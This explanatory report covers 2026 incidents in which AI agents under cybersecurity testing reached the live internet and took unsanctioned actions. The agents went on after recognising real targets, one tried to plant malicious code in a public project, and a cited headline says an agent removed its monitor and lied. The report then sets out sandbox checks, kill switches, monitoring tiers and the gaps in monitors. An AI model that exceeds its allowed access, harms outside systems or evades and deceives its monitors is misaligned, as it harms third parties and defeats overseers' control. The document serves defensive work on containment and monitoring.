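The prompt also falsely stated that the models had no internet access. An outside partner had supplied the test environment, which was connected to the internet, and neither company had checked whether it was. A model relying on the prompt therefore had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

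The false prompt doesn't fully explain the incidents. In all four runs that affected one company, the model eventually recognised that the target was real but did not stop. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added a test in which the agent gets a faulty task with no permitted solution.

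### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a general failure rate

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs (8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

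The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had intentionally allowed internet access, a risk it had considered acceptable with earlier models, and it acknowledges it was too slow to reconsider. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert. The earliest actions had taken place up to three days before it.

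The 8% depends heavily on which models AISI tested. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused material an earlier agent had left online, so an ordinary confidence interval around the 8% would be misleading.

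The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that block harmful cyber activity and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result shows that the set-up can strongly affect the rate.

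Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is also a poor general rate, because it counts only runs that led to unauthorised access and comes from a wide range of tests. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than 8%, but nobody can calculate it from these tests. Because ordinary users run agents far more often than testers do, even a very low rate could produce many incidents.

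### What a test environment must prove first

Before a dangerous test begins, the testers should show that its agents can't reach real systems. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Someone has to verify this setup before every evaluation. For example, a tester can place a harmless server on the internet and try to contact it from inside the sandbox through every service the agent will be able to use.

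Anthropic also wants the model to try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. The model would be told to stop and report if it succeeded. Such trials can find weaknesses, but by the rule of three, 300 independent failures to escape are still consistent with an escape rate of about 1%, or 100 escapes among 10,000 agents.

The PocketOS deletion showed why every credential in the sandbox should allow only what the task requires. The tester can check this by trying each one on something outside the task, such as another agent's files. Giving each agent its own credential lets responders see which agent did what and cut off one without disrupting the rest. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads a shared credential for one of its internal services.

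The alarm needs to be tested with a drill, preferably at an inconvenient time. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A tester can make a harmless but forbidden connection at a weekend and time how long it takes for someone with the authority to stop the run to look at it. The drill should include some ambiguous alerts, because on 27 June the staff saw the warning and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

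The stop must reach every copy of the agent. OpenAI started shutting down ExploitGym soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version. If a stop works on 99% of 1,200 agents, 12 keep running. Engineers can test it by starting harmless dummy agents wherever real ones could run, including on rarely used machines, and then triggering the stop. They should check the machines' own activity records for agents that are still running, because a list of known agents leaves out unregistered ones. They also need to check that scheduling software doesn't restart the agents, just as a trading firm's kill switch has to block new orders.

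The task itself also needs checking. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised channel. Some of the 198 may have been solvable but very hard, but Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every task has a solution. It also wants them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if somebody misconfigures the network and makes "You do not have internet access" false.

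### How closely to watch an agent

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so Partnership on AI recommends basing the level of monitoring on the stakes, how reversible the action is, and what the agent's design lets it do. Agents with long-term memory or a free choice of tools need closer monitoring than those that follow a fixed sequence of steps.

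For the purchasing agent, the first two factors might lead to these controls:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Drafting a stock list: review a sample later | Sending a supplier a routine question: scan the message before it goes out |
| High stakes | Changing all the prices in the online shop: monitor live, and halt and restore if something looks wrong | Paying a large deposit: block the payment until an independent check approves it |

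Partnership on AI lists work in a sandbox or test environment as an example of a reversible action. The incidents of 2026 show that such work is reversible only if the environment is isolated from real systems. Testers should base the level of monitoring on what the agent could do if the isolation failed, at least until they have verified it.

An alert alone may come too late for irreversible actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its system surfaces concerning activity, but the agents attacking Hugging Face averaged about 80 actions per half hour. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, a laboratory with 20,000 runs a day gets 20 false alarms daily, and staff may start to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes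 dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

### Changes since the incidents

By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity evaluations under the new rules. OpenAI still had many workloads paused until it could move them to stricter environments. AISI decided to require testers to justify internet access each time and began introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

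OpenAI now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs of its frontier models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so under the 30-minute rule staff would have had over 29 hours to stop the runs. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

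An incident in September tested the system more realistically. A model in training reached the live internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and incidents that the system misses would not show up in its alerts.

On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents. The practices include attacking the controls in tests before relying on them, and sending any network traffic that agents need through a monitored gateway. A Senate bill introduced in September would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report any security incident that poses an acute national security risk, but it has not become law (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*).

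In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Laboratories could measure part of this gap by planting harmless violations in their runs without telling the monitors' operators. If a monitor catches 270 of 300 planted violations, it misses about one in ten of the kinds the testers thought to plant.
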